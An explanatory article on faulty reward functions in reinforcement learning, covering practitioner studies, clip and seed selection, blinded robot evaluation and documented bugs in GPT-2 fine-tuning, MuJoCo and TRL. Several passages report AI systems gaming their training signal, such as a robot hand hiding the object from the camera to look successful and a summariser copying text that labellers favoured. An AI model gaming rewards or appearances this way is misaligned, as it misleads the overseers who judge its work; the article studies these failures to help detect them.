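Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Each score averages only ten runs, and random variation pulls correlations towards zero. In the most extreme case, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Thirty more runs gave averages of about 139,000 and 15,000, a gap roughly half the original size but still large. Other differences persisted over 1,000 further runs. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 13,000 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 94,000 at 0.8.

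Results in the paper's appendix suggest, more encouragingly, that a reward close to the task metric transfers better than one tuned to a particular setup. The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55 with 0.05 subtracted. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so subtracting a constant doesn't change which behaviour is best. When Booth and colleagues retested this reward at other discount factors, it did about as well as the original winner at 0.5 and better than the original winner at 0.8, though it lost clearly to another reward at the higher learning rate. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric itself.

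### What 30 practitioners wrote

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning to solve Hungry Thirsty. In a one-hour session, each person chose a reward function, an algorithm and its hyperparameters, trained at least three agents and submitted the best combination. Participants whose agents finished in the top ten received a $10 bonus. During training, the screen plotted the return from the participant's own reward function alongside an independent measure, the number of steps without hunger.

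To check the submitted rewards, the researchers calculated the best policy for each one directly, without using the participant's learning algorithm. They counted a reward as valid if this policy did as well on the task metric as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were in opposite corners.

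The program placed the food and water at random each time a participant trained an agent. If all 12 placements were equally likely, someone who trained three agents had a 30% chance of never training on the hard layout, with food and water in opposite corners. Held-out environments would have helped because the task metric would have dropped in that layout, while the return from the participant's own reward might not have.

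Many participants also overfitted their rewards. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had earlier tried and rejected a reward that did clearly better with at least one of the three neural-network algorithms. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

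The 68% figure depends on a generous definition of "clearly better". A reward qualified if it led by 20,000 over 5,000 training episodes, an average of only 4 of the 200 steps in each episode, with any one algorithm. When Booth and colleagues averaged over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted. Both tests also replaced the participants' hyperparameters with standard ones. Large rewards such as 100 can need different settings from small ones, so some of the rejected rewards may have done better only because they suited the standard settings.

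### A reward that makes drinking for ever the best policy

One participant, P25, submitted the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], under which the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. P25's reasoning sounds sensible. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1.0, and being both is worst, so it gets −1.0. P25 also judged it better to have drunk than to have eaten, so being only hungry gets 0.3 and being only thirsty gets −0.35.

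In the 4×4 grid with food and water in opposite corners, the two are nine steps apart. If an agent that has just drunk reaches the food without getting thirsty, it can eat for ten steps on average, becoming thirsty on the tenth. It then walks back thirsty and hungry. The table compares this trip with staying at the water, ignoring discounting.

| Stage | Steps | Reward for the trip | Reward for drinking instead |
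|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 | 8.65 | 3.0 |
| Walk back | 9 | −9.0 | 2.7 |
| Total | 28 | 2.35 | 8.4 |

Even in the favourable case, the trip to the food earns 6.05 points less than drinking. About 61% of the time, the agent gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back without eating. An agent that never leaves the water collects up to 60 points per episode without ever eating.

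If P25 had changed the 0.3 to 0, drinking would earn nothing, but the trip would still lose 0.35 points because the walk back loses 9. With the task metric as the reward, the same trip earns 10 points and drinking earns 0.

P25 had ranked the four states by how good each is at a single moment, and 83% of participants reasoned in a similar way. But a learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, so it also matters how long the agent can stay in each state and what it must go through to reach a better one. Only about 30% of participants mentioned this. Booth and colleagues identify neglecting accumulated reward as the main cause of the invalid rewards. P23 recognised that rewarding the hungry-only state "is not the way to go", because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food, but then submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which has this fault when food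 and water are in opposite corners.

One likely reason people submitted such rewards, even with the task metric on the screen, is that an agent doesn't always find the best policy for its reward. If P25's agent trained in an easy layout, or hadn't yet discovered how much reward it could get at the water, it might have eaten fairly often and looked successful.

The study covers one small grid world, and Booth and colleagues note that other tasks may lack an agreed task metric to check rewards against. Participants had only an hour, and all but one were students, from undergraduates to PhD candidates. The percentages therefore can't be applied to professional teams, who have more experience and time but usually face harder tasks.

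### How common misaligned rewards are

Most of these results concern the policy that a reward produces. Another test is whether the reward ranks whole trajectories as a person would, and a reward that does is called aligned. In the workshop paper *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*, Muslimani, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) studied how common misalignment is in human-written rewards and how it affects training performance. They argue that designers treat training performance as the main measure of success, although it may not reflect alignment.

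Khandoker, Muslimani and Taylor, from the same research group, sorted 10,000 Hungry Thirsty trajectories by quality for a student poster, *Evaluating the Alignment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*. They compared how human-written rewards and a reference reward ranked the trajectories. Only 5% of the human-written rewards were misaligned among the best trajectories, compared with 78% among the worst. The poster doesn't define how much disagreement counts as misaligned, so the contrast between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

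A faulty reward can pass a test based on a trained policy. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) points out that measuring a policy's performance tests a reward only on the trajectories the reward ranks highest. A reward may order those correctly and still prefer one kind of failure to another for the wrong reasons. This error matters when the agent can't reach the good trajectories, for example early in training or in a harder environment.

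Poor training performance doesn't prove that a reward is wrong, either. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], which did so badly with A2C, makes the correct policy optimal in the easy layout. A designer who used only A2C might have discarded it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) later found that 11 practitioners chose better rewards for Hungry Thirsty when they could see how well each reward agreed with ranked trajectories.

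### When return is the right measure

Return is still a sensible way to compare everything else when the reward stays fixed. Singh and colleagues trained Lunar Lander agents on three versions of the input data and compared them under the game's original reward. The standard inputs scored 231 on average, adding two inputs of random noise reduced the score to 94, and removing the lander's position reduced it to −15. Because all three scores are on the same scale, comparing them shows which inputs helped the agent learn.

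Return is also useful for choosing between saved copies of a policy within one training run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for automated reward writing and found that only four clearly helped. One was to keep the copy that scored highest on its training reward instead of the final copy. Return is essential for finding faults in the learning process, too. If it never rises, the agent isn't learning the rewarded behavior, whether or not the reward is correct.

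Comparisons between algorithms need more care, because the designer may have tuned the reward for one of them. Booth and colleagues note that researchers often use the same reward to train agents and to measure their success, which gives the algorithm it was tuned for an unfair advantage. They recommend defining one version of the reward to specify the problem and a second, adjustable version to help a particular algorithm learn. Researchers can then change the second version freely and compare the results on the first.

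A benchmark's fixed reward can itself be faulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 policies trained on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a human-shaped robot. Nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, but the two raters, both authors of the paper, judged that all nine moved unnaturally. Two simple policies programmed by hand for the paper, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place, scored about as well as the trained policies.

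## What selected recordings leave out

Most practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey checked their rewards by watching the trained agent. A recording doesn't depend on the coded reward, so it can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the return. Anyone who sees the warehouse robot pressed against a rack until time runs out will know something is wrong. But a recording covers only a few episodes out of thousands, and its value depends on how they were chosen.

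### How many clips it takes

Suppose a fault appears in 5% of episodes. The probability that none of ten randomly chosen clips shows the fault is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A designer would need to watch 59 clips to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| Episodes with the fault | Chance that ten random clips all miss it | Clips for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 | 5 |
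| 20% | 0.11 | 14 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 299 |

For rare faults, the last column is close to 3 divided by the frequency. The figures in that column are correct only if the viewer recognises the fault every time. A viewer who notices it only half the time needs 119 clips for a fault with a frequency of 5%.

Choosing clips after filming can hide even a very common fault. If half of all episodes are faulty, someone who films 20 and shows the best three can show three clean ones 99.98% of the time. If 80% are faulty, the chance is still 79%.

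### Best-looking and highest-scoring clips

The "best" clip can mean the one that looks best or the one with the highest coded return, and a sign error makes these nearly opposite. When the warehouse robot reaches the shelf using 30 units of energy, the reward function with the sign error gives 27 for a trip with no contacts and 51 for a trip with 12. A program that saves the highest-scoring episodes will therefore save the ones with the most collisions, and the designer will probably see the problem at once. A person who picks the smoothest trip for a presentation will hide the problem. A designer who looks for failures among the lowest-scoring arrivals will also miss it, because those trips have the fewest contacts.

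Sorting recordings by return doesn't help reveal the weight error. Twelve contacts now lower the return by 0.24 points, less than three units of energy use do, so the order depends almost entirely on arrival and energy use.

Showing failures first is a sensible alternative, but it depends on how failure is defined. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes and revises control code for a humanoid robot. The system records rollouts from several starting states and gives the model the first unsuccessful one, if any. If success for the warehouse robot meant only reaching the shelf, a trip with 12 contacts would count as a success, and this rule would not select it as a failure. The paper also notes that the model gets feedback from only one rollout and is not given the overall success rate.

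### Best seeds and saved copies

Selection can also happen before filming, when developers choose which training run to record. They often train the same agent several times with different random seeds, and the results may differ a lot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like results from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the paper reports only one, so the experiment shows that such gaps can occur but not how often.

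Henderson and colleagues criticised researchers for reporting only their top few runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) noted that several known codebases included code to search for the best seed. *Let's Play Again* (2019) described the danger as a multiple comparisons problem, in which someone who tries enough seeds will probably find a good result by luck.

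Seed selection can completely hide a fault in the reward. Suppose the sign error leads 80% of training runs to the leaning policy, while the rest settle on driving to the shelf. A designer who trains five seeds has a 67% chance of getting at least one that reaches the shelf. If the designer keeps that one, 59 random clips of it may all look acceptable, because they all come from the same training run. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of data collection for robot learning, reports that each policy in its real-world results came from one training run, and that its error bars therefore describe variation between trials, not between training runs.

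Developers also choose among copies of the policy saved during training, called checkpoints. In the sign-error run, an earlier checkpoint reaches the shelf with six contacts, and the last one leans on a rack. A developer who judges by appearance will keep the earlier checkpoint, which may be a reasonable policy to use. But the wrong sign stays in the code and can cause problems when someone trains for longer.

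### Starting positions, clip length and camera angle

If the robot starts with a clear path to the shelf, it has nothing to hit, so a wrong contact weight makes no visible difference. People may choose such a start without meaning to. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to evaluating robot policies, points out that people who work closely with a robot know how to arrange the scene so that it succeeds.

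Short clips miss faults that take time to appear. Suppose the robot scrapes along a rack for six steps near the middle of a 40-step trip. Of the 31 possible ten-step clips, 16 miss the scrape entirely. A ten-step clip of the robot that circles to collect its movement bonus is even less informative, because the robot looks like it is driving somewhere.

A recording also leaves out whatever the camera can't see. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the image as visual cues. That robot learned from people's judgements of its videos, so it was rewarded for looking successful. A robot with a hand-written reward is not rewarded for that, but the camera still can't see a contact on its far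 side. Effort is even harder to film, because two motors may be straining against each other in an arm that isn't moving.

### How the choice of clips changes people's judgement

In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) tested whether a better choice of clips helps people judge an agent. They trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched five short clips of each of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose which agent should play on their behalf. Some clips were the first ones recorded, some were random, and some were chosen by an algorithm also called HIGHLIGHTS. The algorithm picks moments when the agent's choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values (the agent's estimates of the return that will follow each action).

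In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with the first clips recorded, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The first clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early in the game. In a second experiment, with 48 people, participants did better on the hardest comparison with a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids similar clips. People weren't reliably more confident when they were more accurate in either experiment. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it omits.

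*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, a later study of 133 people by Huber, Weitz and colleagues, used Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards, one of which added a penalty of 100 for being eaten. Participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS-style clips were better at identifying what mattered in each agent's strategy than those who saw random clips. The choice of clips made more difference than adding coloured maps of the agent's attention.

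HIGHLIGHTS has a weakness when the reward is wrong, even though these results seem to count against random sampling, because it relies on the agent's own Q-values, which come from the coded reward. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people consider important. With the robot's sign error, touching a rack earns 2 points, so the algorithm would probably select moments near racks. With the weight error, a contact changes the return by only 0.02 points, so the algorithm would be unlikely to select a moment because of it.

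*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes an agent with an actual weight error. In the game Frogger, a frog crosses a road and then jumps across logs on a river to reach a lilypad. The normal penalty for dying in the river was 200 points, but one agent received a penalty of 10,000, twice the reward for reaching a lilypad. This agent never drowned in 2,000 test games, and it never got past the first level either. It crossed the road and refused to jump onto the logs, until a car hit it or it ran out of moves. (It also started with lower value estimates, which discouraged exploration, so the penalty may not be the only cause.)

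The study showed clips of this agent and two others to 82 people and analysed 77 responses, using 11 rules for choosing the clips. None of the rules made the fault clear. Viewers thought the agent needed practice everywhere, when its main problem was jumping onto logs. For comparisons between the three agents, the best rule depended on the question. The paper scored the mismatch between viewers' opinions and actual performance from 0 (none) to 1 (complete):

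| Clips shown | Mismatch on level reached | Mismatch on need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half common, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Viewers were about equally confident whichever clips they saw. The mixture of typical and unusual clips did well on both questions, which is a good argument for combining them. More variety didn't always help, since a summary with one clip of each of six kinds left viewers less confident and often wrong.

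### What people can infer about a reward from video

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's reward from explanations of its behaviour, which is closer to the designer's question. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents on different rewards and asked 100 people recruited online which of the four rewards each agent was pursuing. People were right 53% of the time with video clips and between 22.5% and 34.9% of the time with three other kinds of explanation, compared with 25% for guessing.

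Two of the rewards differed only in sign. One gave the agent 0.5 points for every time step it stayed alive, and the other took away 0.5 points, so the second agent learned to die quickly. Out of 100 answers about video of the second agent, 45 were right, and 21 said it was trying to survive. Participants were often overconfident. Designers know their task better than these participants and can watch for longer, but they don't have a list of four rewards that includes the right one.

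Weights are harder to infer than signs. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants watched a simulated car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, among other rewards, and judged which it preferred. Of those who saw random clips, 18% were right, compared with 26% of those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. When participants saw still images with bars showing the expected value of each reward term, accuracy rose to 44% and 55%, respectively. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a designer who entered a weight of 8 instead of 5 is unlikely to notice the error by watching video.

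### Blinded trials in robotics

Robotics researchers have developed precautions against favourable selection when they test policies on physical robots. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* recommends that the designer write the success criteria and someone else do the scoring, which makes gaps in the criteria easier to detect. It also recommends detailed criteria, such as requiring a robot to empty a cup and put it back without tipping it over. For the warehouse robot, changing "reaches the shelf" to "reaches the shelf without touching a rack" would make any run with rack contact count as a failure.

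Several papers from September and October 2026 also hide the policy's identity from the person running the test. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the operator runs every policy from one starting arrangement, in random order, before moving to the next. *Mulligan* reshuffles anonymous labels for each arrangement and reveals them only after the session. It runs the policies in a single session because an earlier policy went from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in 8, from identical starting conditions, after an unrelated change to the lab. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) restores each layout from photographs. It drops five layouts that the team couldn't reproduce reliably before scoring them, so the results couldn't influence the choice.

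Researchers agree less on how many trials to run. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, reports that a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 blind trials per task, policy and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation. The review calculates that measuring one success rate to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reduces the number of trials needed with a procedure that checks the evidence as results come in. The procedure also accepts finer measures than success or failure.

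Blinding stops an evaluator from favouring a policy, but the evaluator still needs to know what to look for. If two policies come from the same faulty reward, a blinded evaluator may just pick the one that scrapes fewer racks.

### A viewing protocol

The following procedure adapts these precautions to checking a reward by eye.

1. **Fix the rule before watching.** Write down the seeds, the checkpoint, the starting positions, the camera view, the number of clips and what counts as a fault. Include the starts in which the penalties should matter, such as those with a rack in the way.
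2. **Sample whole episodes at random.** Twelve unedited episodes from each of five seeds make 60, enough to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears in 5% of episodes from those five policies. Five seeds are a much smaller sample of training runs. If one run in five goes wrong, all five will miss it 33% of the time.
3. **Add the extremes of each term.** Run perhaps 1,000 episodes in simulation and watch those with the highest and lowest total of each feature, which for the robot means at most eight more clips. Sort by the raw count of contacts, before the program multiplies it by the weight, so that a wrong sign or size can't affect the order. Ten random clips would miss a pile-up that happens in 1% of episodes about 90% of the time, but sorting by contacts puts it first. This only works for quantities that the program measures correctly.
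4. **Give the clips to someone else.** The viewer should not know which version of the reward produced each clip. Showing the contact count and energy use on screen makes up for what the camera can't see. The same clips can later help test the reward itself, if the viewer also ranks them.
5. **Report the counts.** State how many policies the team trained, how many episodes it recorded, how many someone watched and how many had a fault. Count the random clips separately from the extreme ones, which overstate how common a fault is. No faults in 59 random episodes suggests a rate below about 5%, whereas by the same standard three clean random clips are compatible with a rate as high as 63%.

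## Recorded errors and how they were found

In 2019, OpenAI was training GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. While reorganising its code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers slept through the training run and noticed the problem only afterwards.

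Labellers in this project read four continuations of the same passage and picked the best, and a separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Hand-written code then combined the reward model's score with a penalty, and the sign error was in that code. The reward model still gave high scores to cheerful text and low scores to offensive text.

### Why the text stayed fluent

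The correct reward for a continuation was

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the model in training gives to the continuation, ρ is the probability the original GPT-2 gives to it, and β is a weight. Averaged over the model's outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its original distribution of text. The penalty keeps the language natural. When Ziegler and colleagues left it out of a similar experiment, the model wrote phrases like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

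The paper explains that reversing the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the KL penalty. This makes sense if the bug changed the sign of the whole of R and then changed the penalty's sign again, returning it to normal. Reversing each term only once would have rewarded the model for moving away from natural language. The paper doesn't print the faulty code, but the double reversal fits the result.

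| What training maximised | Expected text |
|---|---|
| r − KL penalty (correct) | Cheerful and fluent |
| −r + KL penalty (whole reward reversed) | Gibberish |
| −r − KL penalty (penalty reversed again) | Fluent, but as bad as possible by the labellers' standards |

A single reversal of the whole reward would have been obvious, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose β is 0.5, and the model always writes the same 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which the original GPT-2 would choose one time in a million. The logarithm is then 24 × ln(1,000,000), or about 332, so the reversed penalty adds 166 points. The reward model's scores had a standard deviation of only 1 on the original model's text, so sentiment would hardly have affected the total. The model would have learned to write improbable strings, and anyone who glanced at the output would have seen that something was wrong.

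With the penalty back to normal, only the preference between fluent continuations changes. Ziegler and colleagues show that the best policy under the correct reward gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ·e^(r/β). Replacing r with −r gives ρ·e^(−r/β). Both expressions contain ρ, the original model's probability, so text that was very unlikely under that model tends to stay unlikely. If two continuations are equally likely under the original model and score 1 and −1, correct training at β = 0.5 makes the better one about 55 times as likely as the worse one, and the faulty training reverses that ratio.

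OpenAI had told its labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if it was cheerful. The reward model learned to give such text very low scores, which the reversed sign turned into high rewards.

### What the researchers could have seen

Neither the paper nor OpenAI's post about it shows a learning curve for the faulty run. A plot of the reward used for training would have risen as usual, while a plot of the reward model's raw score would have fallen.

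A plot of the KL divergence might also have looked normal. In the sentiment experiments, the program automatically adjusted β by up to 2% per update to keep the divergence near a target of 10. If the faulty run used this mechanism, the adjustment would have worked as intended, because the penalty ended up with the right sign. If the whole reward had been reversed, including the penalty, raising β would have pushed the model further from natural language, and the divergence would probably have far exceeded the target.

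Ziegler and colleagues propose a remedy modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker who notices a problem stop the production line. Their version would let any labeller stop a training run. The remedy depends on labellers seeing the model's output during training, as they did in the project's "online" experiments. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports a typical delay of about 30 minutes between generating a sample and receiving its label. If the faulty run worked this way, people were reading the explicit text well before the researchers woke up but had no way to stop the training.

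The online system also collected data that could have served as a warning. At a steady rate, it showed labellers two continuations from the current model beside two from the original GPT-2, to estimate how often people preferred the current model's. Under the reversed reward, that share should have fallen towards zero. An automatic rule to stop training when the share dropped below, say, 30% would have ended the run even with nobody awake.

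### Summaries that were suspiciously good

The same project had a less obvious fault in its summarisation task. OpenAI asked labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying, which has much the same effect as leaving a penalty term out of a hand-written reward. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied sentences from the source. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were new, compared with 96.7% in human-written summaries.

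Labellers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, a result that Ziegler and colleagues call worrisome. They investigated by counting copied sentences and found that labellers could work quickly by favouring copied text. Evaluation by the same labellers could not reveal this, because they applied the same shortcut when judging the trained model. Copying did help accuracy, as the researchers judged 29 of 30 of the model's news summaries accurate, compared with 19 of 30 for a model trained on human-written summaries.

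### Contact costs that were always zero

The errors in the MuJoCo environments went uncorrected for much longer. These environments are robot tasks, built on the MuJoCo physics simulator, that researchers use to compare learning algorithms. The Farama Foundation's announcement of their fifth version, *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them. In two of the tasks, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Humanoid, the robot earns points for staying upright and moving forward, and loses points for large motor forces and hard contacts.

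On 20 June 2019, pratikac reported in the GitHub issue *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that 84 of the 111 numbers describing Ant's state were always zero. These were the contact forces, which can't all be zero when a robot is standing on the ground. Another user found the same fault in Humanoid with version 2.0 of the simulator, and pointed out that it changed the reward, because the contact cost depends on those forces. The contact cost's weight was correct in the code, but multiplying it by zero had the same effect as setting it to zero.

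The maintainers advised users to keep using the older simulator. In a separate GitHub thread, users doubted that a similar report should be closed, since contact forces are part of the reward. Nearly three years after the first report, JamesKCS (2022) reported in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* that every contact force was zero over 10 million random steps. After switching to the older simulator, the same user saw forces across the whole permitted range.

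Neither report includes a learning curve, and both users found the fault by looking at the raw state. For Ant, a curve probably wouldn't have helped. The current default settings clip each of the 78 force values to between −1 and 1 and use a weight of 0.0005, so the contact cost can't exceed 0.039 points per step. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, that is at most 39 points, compared with 1,000 points for staying upright.

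The missing cost is harder to estimate for Humanoid because the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* gives two conflicting limits for it. The formula caps the squared contact force at 10 and then multiplies it by 0.0000005, so the cost can't exceed 0.000005 points per step. The table of settings on the same page applies the cap of 10 to the cost itself, which could then reach twice the survival bonus of 5. This second limit is two million times the first. The missing term was irrelevant if the formula is correct, but it could have changed how the robot walked if the table is.

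### A decision based on different rewards

In 2022, the maintainers released a fourth version of the environments with a newer simulator interface. Humanoid's contact cost still didn't work. The Farama Foundation describes this as a bug in one place on its page and as a removal in another, so it is unclear whether the change was intentional.

Ant's maintainers deliberately left out the contact cost by default, but their reason was mistaken. They had seen worse performance when the robot's observations included contact forces, and made the forces optional. A contributor later noticed that including the forces also added the contact cost to the reward, so the returns the maintainers had compared came from different reward functions. In a December 2022 discussion, reproduced in Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a maintainer conceded that the original justification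 was wrong and promised new experiments. He thought a note in the documentation would be enough.

The fifth version included contact costs by default in both tasks. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* date its full release to 8 October 2024, so people who used Humanoid with the newer simulators trained without a working contact cost for more than five years after the first report.

Nobody has established how much this affected published research. In the 2019 thread, one user asked whether learning curves from the affected environments could still be trusted. Another replied that comparing results across simulator versions was pointless, but comparing algorithms within one version was as valid as before. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn which algorithm earns more of a given reward. It doesn't settle another worry raised in the thread, that one algorithm might beat another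 in the newer version but lose to it in the older one.

The older environments remain available so that researchers can reproduce past results. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* warns that Ant and Humanoid results from the second and third versions are not directly comparable with those from the fourth. A new paper can still use Humanoid-v4, so readers need to check the version number before comparing its scores with those in other papers.

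### A survival bonus for falling over

The fifth version also corrected the survival bonus. Humanoid should earn 5 points for each step its torso is between 1 and 2 metres high, and Ant should earn 1 point for each step it meets a similar condition. Before the correction, the program also gave the bonus on steps that failed the condition. By default, an episode ends at the first such step, so each fall added one unearned bonus.

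The undeserved 5-point bonus is tiny for a trained Humanoid, adding only 0.1% to the 5,000 points in survival bonuses from an episode of 1,000 upright steps. For an untrained robot that falls on its 20th step, it makes up 5 of the 100 survival points. Because the step on which the robot fell earned the same bonus as an upright step, the robot could learn to avoid falling only from the loss of later rewards. The Farama Foundation reports that the correction led to faster learning and refers readers to a GitHub discussion for details. Its documentation doesn't record when the error began or how anyone found it.

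The same release added a similar, optional correction for CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. By default, the agent still earns a point on the step that ends the episode, but users can now switch this off.

Some of the recorded values for individual reward terms were wrong too. According to the Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the entry for control cost, the penalty for large motor forces, sometimes contained the contact cost instead. The announcement lists another error in which the control entry omitted its weight, so a cost weighted at 0.1 would have looked ten times too large. These errors didn't change the reward used for training, but they could have misled anyone who plotted the terms to check it.

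### Errors disclosed in 2026

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes an error in TRL, a widely used Hugging Face library for training language models. The error affected the KL penalty in TRL's version of GRPO, an algorithm that scores several answers to the same question and compares each with the group. To correct the penalty for differences between two models, the program should multiply each token's contribution by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that token. Under one setting, it used the average ratio for the whole answer instead.

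Suppose three tokens have ratios of 0.5, 1 and 3. Using their average, 1.5, for every token makes the correction three times too large for the first and half the proper size for the third. The ratios are always positive, so this substitution can't reverse a sign. It acts like a weight error that varies from token to token, but it affects the penalty's correction rather than a reward term.

A contributor found the error by comparing the code with the published specification for DeepSeek-V3, another language model. Bajaj states that in affected runs the loss fell, the reward rose and benchmark scores looked plausible, but presents no curves or measurements from those runs. This claim has much weaker support than the description of the bug. The number of affected runs is unknown.

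Bajaj also argues that no measurement during training could have revealed the error without comparison to an external specification. This seems too strong, since a table in the same paper lists auditing the per-token ratio as a way to detect it. The numbers for that audit were available in the program, but someone had to know what values to expect.

Another correction, which the Farama Foundation released in Gymnasium on 22 April 2026, made the tool for normalising rewards work the same way whether a program runs one environment or several at once. The release notes don't describe the earlier difference or its effect on training.

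### Which checks would have caught them

Three checks would each have caught a different set of these errors: measuring the task separately from the reward, plotting each reward term, and comparing the reward with ranked trajectories. The table gives a judgement for each case because none of the published accounts describes testing these checks on the faulty code.

| Error | Task metric | Per-term plot | Ranked trajectories |
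|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward for GPT-2 | Yes, with an automatic alarm | Yes, if it shows the score before the reversal | Yes, if they test the final reward |
| Preference for copied summaries | Yes, by counting copied sentences | No | Yes, if the researchers rank the summaries |
| Contact cost of zero | Unlikely | Yes, as a flat line at zero | Only if some differ mainly in contact force |
| Survival bonus for falling | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
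| Wrong KL correction in TRL | Only if the model gets noticeably worse | Possibly | No |

In the GPT-2 case, only the reward that reached the learning algorithm had the wrong sign, so a check would have had to look there to find the error. A test of the reward model alone would have passed, because the model would have correctly ranked a cheerful continuation above an explicit one.

All three checks would probably have missed the survival bonus error. Every Humanoid episode that ends in a fall gets the extra 5 points, so they don't change the order of those episodes, and 5 points is too few to stand out on a plot. A simple software test would work better. A programmer could place the simulated robot on the ground, run one step and confirm that the survival bonus is zero.

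### Errors that nobody reported

These cases can't show how common such errors are. Most come from public code, where outsiders could inspect the values or compare the program with a specification. The GPT-2 case is known because researchers chose to describe an embarrassing mistake, and the model's output made the error impossible to overlook once someone read it. A company whose private code sets a robot's contact penalty ten times too small may never notice, and has little reason to publish the error if it does.

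Bajaj's collection of incidents has a similar limit because it includes only failures that became public, so it leaves out those that nobody has found. Of the 36 failures it covers, all in AI systems already in use, 53% were "silent", meaning that people discovered them only through audits, complaints or manual reviews, often after weeks or months.

Selection also affects which methods of discovery appear in the record. In none of the published accounts did someone find a wrong sign or weight from a learning curve, though people may still find errors this way. If a curve collapses in the first hour because of a misplaced minus sign, the programmer will probably fix the line and restart training without writing about it.

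## Measuring the task separately from the reward

Several of the recorded errors were found because someone looked at a quantity other than the return, such as the number of copied sentences or the raw contact forces. Programs can make this check routine by computing a task metric, which measures success or harm separately from the reward and isn't used in training. Examples include the warehouse robot's arrival rate and contact count, and the number of steps without hunger in Hungry Thirsty. Calculating these metrics doesn't involve the reward's signs or weights, so they can get worse while the return rises.

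### Building a metric that can contradict the reward

The designer should write the metric, and the values that would count as failure, before the first training run. A designer who chooses the metric after seeing the results may pick whichever one makes the new policy look best. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a comparison of methods for stabilising language-model training in which the ranking depended on the measure. A method called COMBO had the highest accuracy on held-out questions at step 40. A method called GSPO reached the highest training reward within 100 steps, while COMBO came fourth on that measure but had not finished the 100 steps. Verma recommends naming the measure and the training budget in advance, with a held-out measure as the main one.

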